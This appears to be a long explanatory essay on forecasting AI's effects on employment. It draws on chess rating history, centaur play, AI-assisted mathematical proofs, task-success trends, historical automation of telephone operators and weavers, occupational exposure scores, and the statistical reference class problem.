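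The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when they wrote code to run finished models and serve them to users. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. At 25 percent success, the average time is 0.5 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75 hours, a saving of 8 percent. At 79 percent, it is 0.5 + 0.21 × 3 = 1.13 hours, a saving of 62 percent, so a success rate about three times as high saves more than seven times as much labour.

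The computing is also still expensive. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which is more than many people earn in a week. OpenAI pays for both the agents and the researchers, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development". But EconoTimes reports that the median researcher, answering a hypothetical survey question, would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the agents. This suggests that researchers already see AI as a substitute for some of their colleagues.

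AI research in late 2026 therefore resembles a farm around 1930, where a tractor did some of the work and horses did the rest. But the agents are improving much faster than tractors did, and a company can install better software overnight. OpenAI's results also cover only work done on a computer, so they are weak evidence about jobs like nursing or plumbing.

City horses are probably the better comparison for jobs done entirely on a screen. Most city horses disappeared within about fifteen years because engines could do nearly all their work. Employment in a screen-based occupation could plausibly fall in a similar way once AI can do all its tasks reliably and for less than the workers cost, unless customers insist on a person. Jobs that mix screen work with physical or personal tasks are more like the work of farm horses, and people may share them with machines for decades.

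## What does chess show about machines overtaking people?

Computers passed the best human chess players in about 2006, after half a century of fairly regular improvement. People who forecast AI draw different lessons from this. Some are alarmed that machines can overtake people suddenly even when they improve steadily. Others are more hopeful, arguing that a person with a machine beats a machine alone, so workers should learn to use AI. Others take comfort that people still play and watch chess long after computers surpassed them. These lessons rest on different evidence, so one can be right while another is wrong.

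### How sudden was the defeat?

*Horses* (2025), the essay by Andy Jones that revived Leontief's comparison, also uses chess. According to Jones, computer chess has improved by about 50 Elo points a year since people began tracking it in 1985. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would have lost 90 percent. Jones argues that progress was steady but people lost their lead suddenly, and that AI may overtake people at work in the same way.

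An Elo rating measures playing strength on a scale where the difference between two ratings gives the expected score of a game. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a player whose rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a 100-point lead raises a player's expected score to 0.64. An expected score of 0.9 requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or 381.7 points. To fall from 0.9 to 0.1, a player has to go from that far ahead to that far behind, a swing of about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years, not ten. A ten-year swing centred on equal ratings would lower the expected score from 0.81 to 0.19. Jones also refers to games won, whereas expected score counts a draw as half a point. Strong players draw many games, so the true swing would have to be larger than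 763 points.

The year 2000 also looks too late as a starting point. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Subtracting 50 points a year for six years puts the best program of 2000 at about 2600. Kasparov could have expected to score about 81 percent against it, but a grandmaster rated 2500 only 36 percent. The comparison is rough because the Swedish list rates programs by their games against each other, and its scale may not match the human one exactly.

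Jones's claim about the pace is better supported. AI Impacts puts the best program at about 800, a beginner's rating, in 1957. That implies an average gain of 43 points a year up to 2006, and the list's later figures imply 47 a year from then until 2020. The 1957 rating comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, but the later data are better. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, equalled four years of progress, and part of it came from faster computers that the Swedish testers introduced at the same time as a new version of Rybka.

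A straight line from 1957 to 2006 shows roughly when programs would have overtaken players of different strengths.

| Human player | Rating | Program expects to score 10% | Program expects to score 50% | Program expects to score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average player | 1500 | 1964 | 1973 | 1982 |
| Professional level | 2200 | 1981 | 1990 | 1999 |
| Kasparov | 2851 | 1996 | 2005 | 2014 |

Each player goes from winning nearly every game against programs to losing nearly every game in about 18 years, but programs needed 49 years to go from beginner to world champion. Jones's lesson holds loosely for an individual player, but not for chess players as a group. If people in an occupation differ as much in skill as chess players do, AI could take decades to overtake all of them. It would take much less time if most of them did the work about equally well.

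Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found a similar pattern in go, while backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the human range instead of four. She also gives a reason to expect general AI to move faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of computing power. If that power doubled every eighteen months, hardware alone would add 20 to 40 points a year, most of the historical trend. Grace estimates from the loose link between brain size and intelligence that a person with a brain twice as large would play about 300 points better. She calls this estimate very rough, but an AI that gained as much from each doubling of hardware would cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did.

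### How long did human help matter?

A centaur is a human and a machine that make decisions as a team. The name comes from freestyle chess, in which players may use computers however they like. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the largest freestyle tournaments, a series of eight between 2005 and 2008. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes for a game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move.

People often say that the centaurs beat the best computers of their day. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested whether they also played better moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Centaurs produced 85 of the best 100 performances when ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, but they did slightly worse than the computers when judged by the average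 size of their errors.

This is weaker support for centaurs than the 85 suggests. A team that consults several programs and plays the move most of them recommend will tend to match another program too, whether or not the human adds anything. But the measure of errors may be unfair to the centaurs, because the computers that did best on it were playing a series of test matches in which they had more time. Regan had good reason to judge the moves with Stockfish rather than Rybka, which he had relied on in an earlier version of the study, because many teams had used Rybka themselves.

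Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* explains that the human usually decided which program to trust when the programs' advice conflicted, rather than judging the chess itself. This is hard to do well. Suppose a player and a program disagree in 20 positions, and the program is right in 18 of them. A perfect judge would overrule it twice and improve the team's play. A player who overrules it in those two positions, but also in three where it was right, leaves the team with one fewer correct move than the program would have made alone, despite knowing something the program doesn't.

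Researchers have since built artificial centaurs to study this problem. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, a much stronger one that learned by playing against itself. Always choosing the better of the two programs' moves would have improved on Leela considerably. But a chess expert could identify only a small share of the cases where Maia's move was better, and more expertise soon stopped helping. A neural network trained to choose between the moves, without any chess expertise, did better than the expert.

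According to Marginal Revolution, single chess programs became so strong that switching between them no longer made sense. Programs built on different principles later made switching useful again, but by then another program was making the choice. One such system combined up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero and played better than AlphaZero alone. This is more worrying than Kasparov's defeat for people who expect to keep their jobs by supervising AI systems, because a machine can also learn to choose between machines.

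Correspondence chess may be an exception. Players have days for each move, and the international federation lets them use computers. Jon Edwards, a correspondence world champion, argues that computers plan badly. In one game of his championship final, he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn by one square, a manoeuvre he thinks no computer would have found. A program that searches move by move could easily miss such a distant goal.

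But that game was a draw. All the other games in the final were also draws except two, which Edwards won because one opponent entered the wrong move and another withdrew. These results can't settle the dispute anyway, because his opponents were also people with computers. A proper test would match players like Edwards against the same programs on equally powerful hardware, with a novice entering the moves. Without such a test, the best guess is that human planning still helps occasionally, but rarely by enough to win a game.

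It is hard to say exactly when centaurs lost their advantage. Regan found that the freestyle teams still led on matching moves when he added programs from the five years after the last tournament. So human help may have been worth a few years of software progress, which is useful to a worker but short compared with a career.

### Why people still play

People kept playing serious chess after computers overtook them, and AI Impacts thinks top players had probably improved by learning from the machines. The highest human rating on record when AI Impacts compiled its data was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014, eight years after computers took the lead.

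As with tennis, however, spectators want to watch people compete. The two largest chess websites even forbid players to consult programs in their correspondence games. The ban suits nearly all their users, since a player who secretly follows a computer's advice spoils the game for the opponent. In most other work, the customer has no reason to want such a ban. Someone who orders a translation or a set of accounts wants it to be accurate and cheap, and may be pleased if a machine did it for less.

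Even within chess, spectators' demand for human players protects only some of the work. A grandmaster paid to check an opening for mistakes competes with a free program, while one who plays for an audience does not. Chess is good evidence that demand for human performers can survive, but it provides little evidence of how many people that demand could employ. Most people who play chess are unpaid, and few could live on what spectators pay.

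### Mathematics is a closer match

Chess has fixed rules and clear results, so programs could learn by playing against themselves. Few jobs have both features, but proving theorems does, especially because mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Lean version runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Within a day, Rubinstein had compiled it all without errors, and a second, independently written checker had confirmed the 1.5 million definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

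By Alpöge's account, the work began in early October and at first resembled centaur chess. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and steered towards a situation where they might do the same for the prime numbers. Claude then took over more and more of the work. For example, the argument uses a chain of "theta lifts", a construction that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using about √*X* steps in the chain for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, a length that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge admits to knowing little about some of the mathematics, and had to rely on Claude's summaries to describe it.

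In chess, humans went from superior players to useful partners to spectators over several decades. In this case, much of that change seems to have happened within one project lasting about six weeks. But nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof alone, because no one gave it the same problem without Alpöge's ideas. Regan, by contrast, could compare centaurs with unaided computers in freestyle chess. Alpöge is also describing his collaboration with his employer's product, although the proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's account of how it was found.

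OpenAI's release of ten proofs in Lean suggests that less guidance may sometimes be enough. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the company put the cost at under $2,000 per proof but gave no figure for unsuccessful attempts. He also wanted to see the prompts, which would show how much people had contributed. He writes that many mathematicians were going through "a collective burst of Deep Blue", a reference to the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997.

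People usually want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct, whereas a chess move only has to help win the game. This difference may protect mathematicians for a while. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help write a readable guide to the Riemann proof. The guide's second version ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Alpöge plans to work on understanding the argument and explaining it to others. Mathematicians have plenty of such work now, though AI is already doing some of it.

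### How quickly does AI learn ordinary work?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI overtakes people on a few tasks at a time or on many at once. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding, and then does the same with longer tasks. In a "rising tide", it improves at short and long tasks at the same time.

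Researchers took the US Department of Labor's descriptions of work tasks and kept the tasks for which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. They wrote up to two examples of each of more than 6,000 tasks, and five of 41 models attempted each example. People with experience of the work scored the answers from 1 to 9. Sixty percent of the answers scored at least 7, which meant that a manager would accept them without changes, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's.

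Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate fell from 60 to about 53 percent. In earlier data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, the relationship was four times as steep, which would lower the rate from 60 to about 34 percent. Mertens and colleagues considered whether people had misjudged how long tasks take, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. They think a likelier reason is that METR used software and research problems with definite answers. If so, the crashing wave pattern applies to work that, like chess, has definite answers.

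The Elo formula allows a direct comparison between these results and chess. In that formula, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Going from a 10 to a 90 percent chance of success multiplies the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1, whether the task is winning a game or drafting a report. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from 60 to 70 percent on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. That multiplied their odds by 1.56 in 15 months. At the same pace, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 12 years.

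The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of the METR tasks AI can complete half the time has recently grown about tenfold a year. Given the steeper curve, this growth multiplies AI's odds of completing any given task by 2.9 a year. The same calculation works for OpenAI's agents, whose success rate on research tasks doubled between March and October 2026.

| Kind of work | Recent or historical pace | Years from 10% to 90% success |
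|---|---|---|
| Chess against one opponent | 50 points a year | 15 |
| Text-based tasks from many occupations | 60% to 70% in 15 months | 12 |
| METR's software and research tasks | Tasks ten times as long each year | 4 |
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | 23% to 46% in seven months | 2.4 |

These are extrapolations from short periods, and OpenAI's mix of tasks may have changed. Even so, AI seems to be improving slightly faster at ordinary text-based work than chess programs improved against a given player, and several times faster at software and research. Jones's word "sudden" fits the work of programmers and AI researchers better than it fits chess.

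Mertens and colleagues probably make ordinary work look easier for AI than it is. They gave the models all the information they needed and asked for no more than 700 words, so no task involved finding the right files or talking to several colleagues. They also left out physical tasks. Extending the trend, they expect models to succeed at 88 to 97 percent of their tasks by 2030. They treat this as a fast scenario because the growth of computing power may slow. Even a 95 percent success rate may not be enough to do without people. An employee who used a model for 20 such tasks a day would need to correct about one mistake a day, and might have to check all 20 tasks to find it.

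### Is progress in AI steady?

The chess analogy assumes that progress continues at about the same pace. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that cast doubt on this. The data show the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

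In chess, a sevenfold acceleration would mean gaining 350 points a year and going from 10 to 90 percent in just over two years. But loss doesn't measure how well a model does a job. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet Lorica (2026) gives their scores on a broad index of capabilities as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise solving problems. Loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

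The acceleration may also be partly catch-up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this part of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the change would resemble the Swedish testers' new computers in 2008 more than a lasting increase in pace. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. Broad measures of capability show no break at that point. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor basis for a forecast about jobs.

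Those broad measures do show earlier changes of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time models began to reason at length before answering. The exception was a test that gives models few attempts and no outside tools. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps because each company adopted the same training method at a different time. If so, each lab has sped up only once so far. But a forecaster who had extended OpenAI's trend from 2023 would have expected the gains of the following years to take about twice as long as they did.

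Chess forecasters also had the advantage that people and programs are rated on the same scale. In 1990 anyone could have compared the best program's rating with Kasparov's and estimated when it would catch up. Pretraining loss has no known level that corresponds to a competent accountant or programmer. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. For forecasts about an occupation, the closest thing to a chess rating is how often AI completes that occupation's tasks, but the pace of improvement has changed too much since 2023 to trust a straight line through those results for long.

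## Which cases do the popular analogies leave out?

The cases of bank tellers, accountants, horses and chess players are a poor sample of how machines affect work, because people mostly retell cases with surprising or extreme outcomes. It surprised people that tellers kept their jobs, while the outcome for horses was extreme because they lost nearly all their work. Few people have heard of an occupation that shrank by a fifth over thirty years, because such a gradual decline makes a dull story.

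Suppose machines changed 100 occupations, of which 10 grew, 80 shrank gradually and 10 collapsed. If people still talk about half of the occupations that grew or collapsed but only one in twenty of those that shrank gradually, they will know of five that grew, four that shrank gradually and five that collapsed. Growth will seem to happen 36 percent of the time (5/14) instead of 10 percent, and gradual decline will seem to be the least common outcome when it was the most common.

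People also pick cases that suit their argument. *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Bank of America report that cited tellers, accountants and shop workers to calm fears about AI. The bank's economists added that word processors had moved clerical workers into coordination and communication instead of eliminating their jobs. Some typists surely made that move, but the number of typists fell steeply in the 1990s.

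### Elevator operators and weavers

Elevator operators are the clearest example of an occupation that automation wiped out, but the process took decades. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, the automatic elevator dates from 1900, and Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it. The job consisted almost entirely of one task, which a machine could do long before passengers would accept it. A forecaster in 1925 might easily have decided that elevator operators were safe from automation.

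Handloom weavers in England suffered sooner, mainly through lower pay. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, which draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reports that cotton weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. One power loom could do the work of 10 to 20 handloom weavers. Factory workers' pay stayed at around 120 pence, so the weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning less. These figures are not adjusted for changes in the cost of living. The looms may not explain the whole fall, because many spinners had taken up weaving after machines took over their work, and the extra competition would have lowered weavers' pay.

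Bessen uses weaving to make the opposite point. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose, which required output to grow more than fiftyfold. Both accounts can be true, because the new jobs were in factories and often went to other people. A count of weaving jobs therefore doesn't show that the original weavers lost more than half their income.

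### Telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross measured both for telephone operators. In the early twentieth century, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, then began to install dial telephones and mechanical switches, which let customers connect their own local calls. Each changeover took only minutes, and similar towns made it at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, switched in 1939.

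In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the machines from other changes. They studied 2,845 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50 to 80 percent.

National totals hide this collapse almost completely, as their census figures show.

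| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries | Young, white, American-born women as a share of telephone industry operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 28% |

By 1940, 60 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials, but the country had 38 percent more operators than in 1920. The network had grown, long-distance calls still needed an operator, and hotels and large firms had hired operators for their own switchboards. Someone writing in 1940 could have told the same reassuring story about dial telephones that people now tell about cash machines. The falling share of young women was the warning sign, much as the falling number of foals was an early sign of the horse's decline.

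Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to link about 27,000 operators to the next census, because women's surnames changed when they married. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women of all ages who still worked, the switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

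Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. A switch eliminated operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of the young women in the group, but the share of these women in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly −0.8 to +0.9, so the data don't rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. More of the women became secretaries and waitresses, and the occupations they entered paid about 1 percent less on average. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after a switch.

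AT&T usually raised its prices when it installed the machines, so cheaper telephone calls did not create the new jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that lawyers and doctors may have wanted stenographers all along but had been competing with the telephone company for staff.

The automation of telephone operators' work is an encouraging precedent for AI, because operators made up about as large a share of women's employment as cashiers or customer service workers do of the American workforce today. But a mechanical switch, like a tractor, could not do the displaced workers' next job, while an AI system that answers customers' questions can also draft letters and take notes.

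### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Those ten years have passed, and he was at least partly right about the technology, since Knowable Magazine describes software that reads X-rays as accurately as radiologists do. He was wrong about the need for new radiologists, since American hospitals were still short of them in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and perform procedures, and hospitals have kept ordering more scans.

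Hinton's prediction about radiologists is famous because it failed so visibly, so it is weak evidence of how often such predictions fail, though people often use it to dismiss other forecasts about AI and jobs. Ten years is also a short time in which to test it. Elevator operators kept working for half a century after the automatic elevator was invented. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains that AT&T took nearly a hundred years to finish replacing its operators with a technology that dated from the 1880s. Software spreads faster than switchboards, so radiologists may not have as long, but the evidence so far can't show whether Hinton's forecast was wrong or only early.

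### Counting every occupation

One way to avoid picking cases is to count them all. Bessen checked what had happened by 2010 to each of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Only elevator operators had disappeared mainly because of automation. According to Fox News, which puts the total at 270, another 32 occupations had disappeared because demand for them fell, and five because their technology became obsolete. On these figures, about one occupation in seven had disappeared.

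Bessen classes telegraph operators as obsolete rather than automated, because customers stopped sending telegrams. The distinction matters for his theory of automation, but the operators lost their jobs either way. His count also treats an occupation as surviving if anyone still works in it, so telephone operators and weavers count as survivors whatever happened to their pay.

*False Alarmism* (2017) includes partial declines by adding up the gains and losses in American occupations since 1850. It concludes that technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade, and that growth in existing occupations made up the difference. *Occupational Changes* (Wyatt and Hecker, 2006) found that professional, managerial, clerical, sales and most service workers grew from a quarter of US employment in 1910 to three-quarters in 2000. Such totals can't show whether the farmers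 and labourers who lost work found it in other occupations.

The most popular count instead measures new work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compiled job titles that had appeared since 1940 and found that about 60 percent of recent employment was in them. Bank of America restated this as a claim that 60 percent of today's jobs "didn't exist in 1940", which is stronger because many new titles are specialised versions of old ones. A medical stenographer, for example, does much the same work as any other stenographer. This also explains how most people can have new job titles even though existing occupations provided most of the growth.

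The 60 percent share of workers in new kinds of jobs built up over 78 years, from 1940 to 2018, which is equivalent to about 11 percent a decade at a steady rate. If that pace continued, only about one worker in nine would be in a new kind of job ten years from now, which would not help much if AI displaced people quickly. The figure also leaves out what the new jobs paid and who got them.

People who quote the 60 percent figure rarely mention another result of the same study. *New Frontiers* finds that inventions that automate an occupation's tasks reduce demand for labour, while inventions that make its output more useful increase it. The reduction from automation has grown over the past four decades, but the increase from the other inventions has not.

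### Could anyone have predicted which occupations would shrink?

Many forecasts about AI and jobs rely on exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work a technology could do. In May 2026 Evans argued that such scores would have failed in the past. Accountants would have been near the top of any list of occupations threatened by computers, yet their number grew for decades. Journalists would have been near the bottom of a list for the internet, which barely changed how they worked but destroyed the local monopoly on classified advertising that paid their salaries. Few people in 2005 would have listed taxi drivers as threatened by smartphones, because nobody foresaw Uber.

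Evans also doubts that a list of tasks can describe a job at all. He compares the attempt to early AI researchers' efforts to write down rules for recognising a cat. He concedes that some jobs are a single task that a button can replace, but says they are rare. The elevator operator's job was almost exactly this kind, and Bessen's count suggests that such jobs are indeed rare.

However, accountants, journalists and taxi drivers are a poor sample because they are memorable exceptions. Evans accepts that exposure scores may be "directionally correct" but replies that the exceptions could outweigh the rule. Several studies have checked whether they do, which requires looking at all occupations.

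The best-known scores come from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which rated 702 occupations and put 47 percent of US employment at risk. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) compared the ratings with job growth between 2013 and 2021. Insurance underwriters, which it lists as the occupation most at risk, grew by 16.4 percent, while recreational therapists, the safest, shrank by 8.9 percent. These are again two striking cases, and across all the occupations higher risk did go with worse job growth, though the correlation was only 0.26. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the riskier of two randomly chosen occupations did worse about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

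*Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) matched the text of patents with descriptions of the work people did in each occupation between 1850 and 2020 to measure exposure to new technology. Employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade in occupations whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher. When the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could switch to the others, which offset part of this effect. Exposure and a few other factors together explained only 2 to 5 percent of the differences in employment growth between occupations.

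This was also an easier test than a real forecast. Liu and colleagues used patents from the same decade as the employment changes, and a forecaster at the start of the decade could not have seen those patents. A language model wrote the job descriptions, and it may have used knowledge of what happened later.

The same measures did much better for broad groups of occupations. In every period studied since 1910, employment grew faster in occupations with highly educated workers than in those with the least educated, and technology accounted for 27 to 47 percent of the gap. Random differences between occupations tend to cancel out in a large group, so a score can be useful for office work as a whole even if it is nearly useless for insurance underwriters.

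Even for large groups of workers, the effect of new technology can reverse. Occupations whose thinking tasks were exposed to new technology tended to grow before the 1960s but shrink afterwards, as computers began to replace some of that work instead of supporting it. A forecaster in 1960 who relied on the previous fifty years would have wrongly expected computers to help workers in these occupations.

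Studies of exposure to AI disagree in a similar way. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), nine language models rated how exposed each occupation was. Occupations that ranked higher in 2017 tended to gain more employment share by 2023–24, with a rank correlation of 0.55. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports that Dominski and Lee found that highly exposed occupations lost employment and hours and had more unemployment in the two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

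Timing may explain the difference. Few people used generative AI at work for most of the first period, so the exposed occupations probably grew for unrelated reasons. In the second period, AI may have begun to replace some of the work, although two years is too short to rule out an ordinary downturn in office jobs. Evans is therefore right that exposure scores can't predict which occupations will shrink. But the scores have been informative about broad kinds of work, and his examples don't justify ignoring them there if the forecaster also has evidence that people are using the technology to replace labour.

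## Why can two careful forecasters choose different reference classes?

Counting every occupation stops a forecaster from picking only the memorable ones, but someone still has to decide which outcome to count. Bessen counted occupations that had vanished, and he would probably have found many more if he had counted those that lost half their workers.

Forecasters can choose different reference classes even for a single event. In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Ghislaine Maxwell, who was in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. A reader's comment on Manheim's *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) describes how two forecasters disagreed. One began with death rates for 58-year-old American women, which implied a risk of about 0.3 percent, and thought a 10 percent risk was implausibly high. The other thought those rates were a bad starting point because most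 of the danger to Maxwell did not come from natural causes.

Maxwell survived, but her survival is only weak evidence for the first view. It had a probability of 99.7 percent on that view and 90 percent on the second, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.

### Narrow classes have few members

One event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities. The logician John Venn described this reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference* (Wallmann, 2017) quotes a passage in which Venn considers the life expectancy of John Smith, an Englishman who comes from a particular part of England and may live in a particular province of British India. Each of these facts puts Smith in a different class with its own death rate.

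In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which became the standard rule. In Wallmann's example, 27.3 percent of Austrian men smoke, but 35.7 percent of those aged 32 do. The rule therefore gives Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man, a 35.7 percent chance of being a smoker.

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, proves that using the more specific reference class is the best policy when the frequencies in the specific classes are known exactly. Suppose an outcome occurs in 20 percent of one group and 60 percent of another group of the same size. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. Forecasting 40 percent for everyone gives an average score of 0.24, while forecasting 20 percent for the first group and 60 percent for the second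 gives 0.20.

Forecasters rarely know exactly how often an outcome occurs in a narrow reference class, because narrow classes have few members. Suppose someone wants to estimate the probability that a machine that talks to customers will reduce employment in an occupation within ten years, and the true figure is 50 percent. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reference class | Past cases | True rate in the class | Bias (points) | Typical sampling error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
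|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new office machines | 400 | 30% | 20 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| Machines that serve customers | 40 | 45% | 5 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| Machines that talk to customers | 5 | 50% | 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

The bias is the gap between the class's true rate and 50 percent. The sampling error comes from chance in which cases occurred, and equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a rate *p* and *n* cases. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Here the class of middle breadth has the smallest total error, and the narrowest class has a slightly larger one than the broadest.

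A forecaster can estimate the sampling error from the data but not the bias, because estimating the bias would require already knowing the answer. A careful forecaster who worries most about having too few cases will choose a broad class, and an equally careful one who worries most about including irrelevant cases will choose a narrow one.

### Can statistics choose the class?

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, recommends narrowing a class only by features that correlate with the outcome. An American court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled through New York's Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. It used the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but there was no reason to think that this job correlated with the amount of heroin a person smuggles.

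Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, compares choosing a reference class to fitting a curve through scattered points. A curve that passes through every point fits the noise as well as the pattern, so it predicts new points badly. An overly narrow class has the same fault. Statisticians' formulas for balancing fit against complexity can rank two proposed classes, which is all a court needs when each side offers one, but they can't find the best possible class.

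Both methods work well for house prices, where there are thousands of sales to learn from. But a forecaster who compares thirty past technologies on fifty features will find some that match the outcomes by chance.

A forecaster may also stay with a class that is too broad because its base rate is precise. Wallmann discusses a company that orders 51 percent red balls for its urns, while its Taiwan division orders somewhere between 1 and 52 percent. The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would use 51 percent for an urn from Taiwan, because that figure is exact and lies within the vaguer range. But almost all of the range is below 50 percent, so a bettor should bet against red. By the same reasoning, an exact base rate for all past technologies shouldn't override rough evidence that AI is different.

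Reichenbach's rule does not determine which class to use when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid. So did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he paid seems to be 90 percent if he counts as a Scout and 67 percent if he counts as a Canadian.

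We can tell from the counts, though not from the percentages, whether Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would be eleven people if none were both. Only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he certainly paid.

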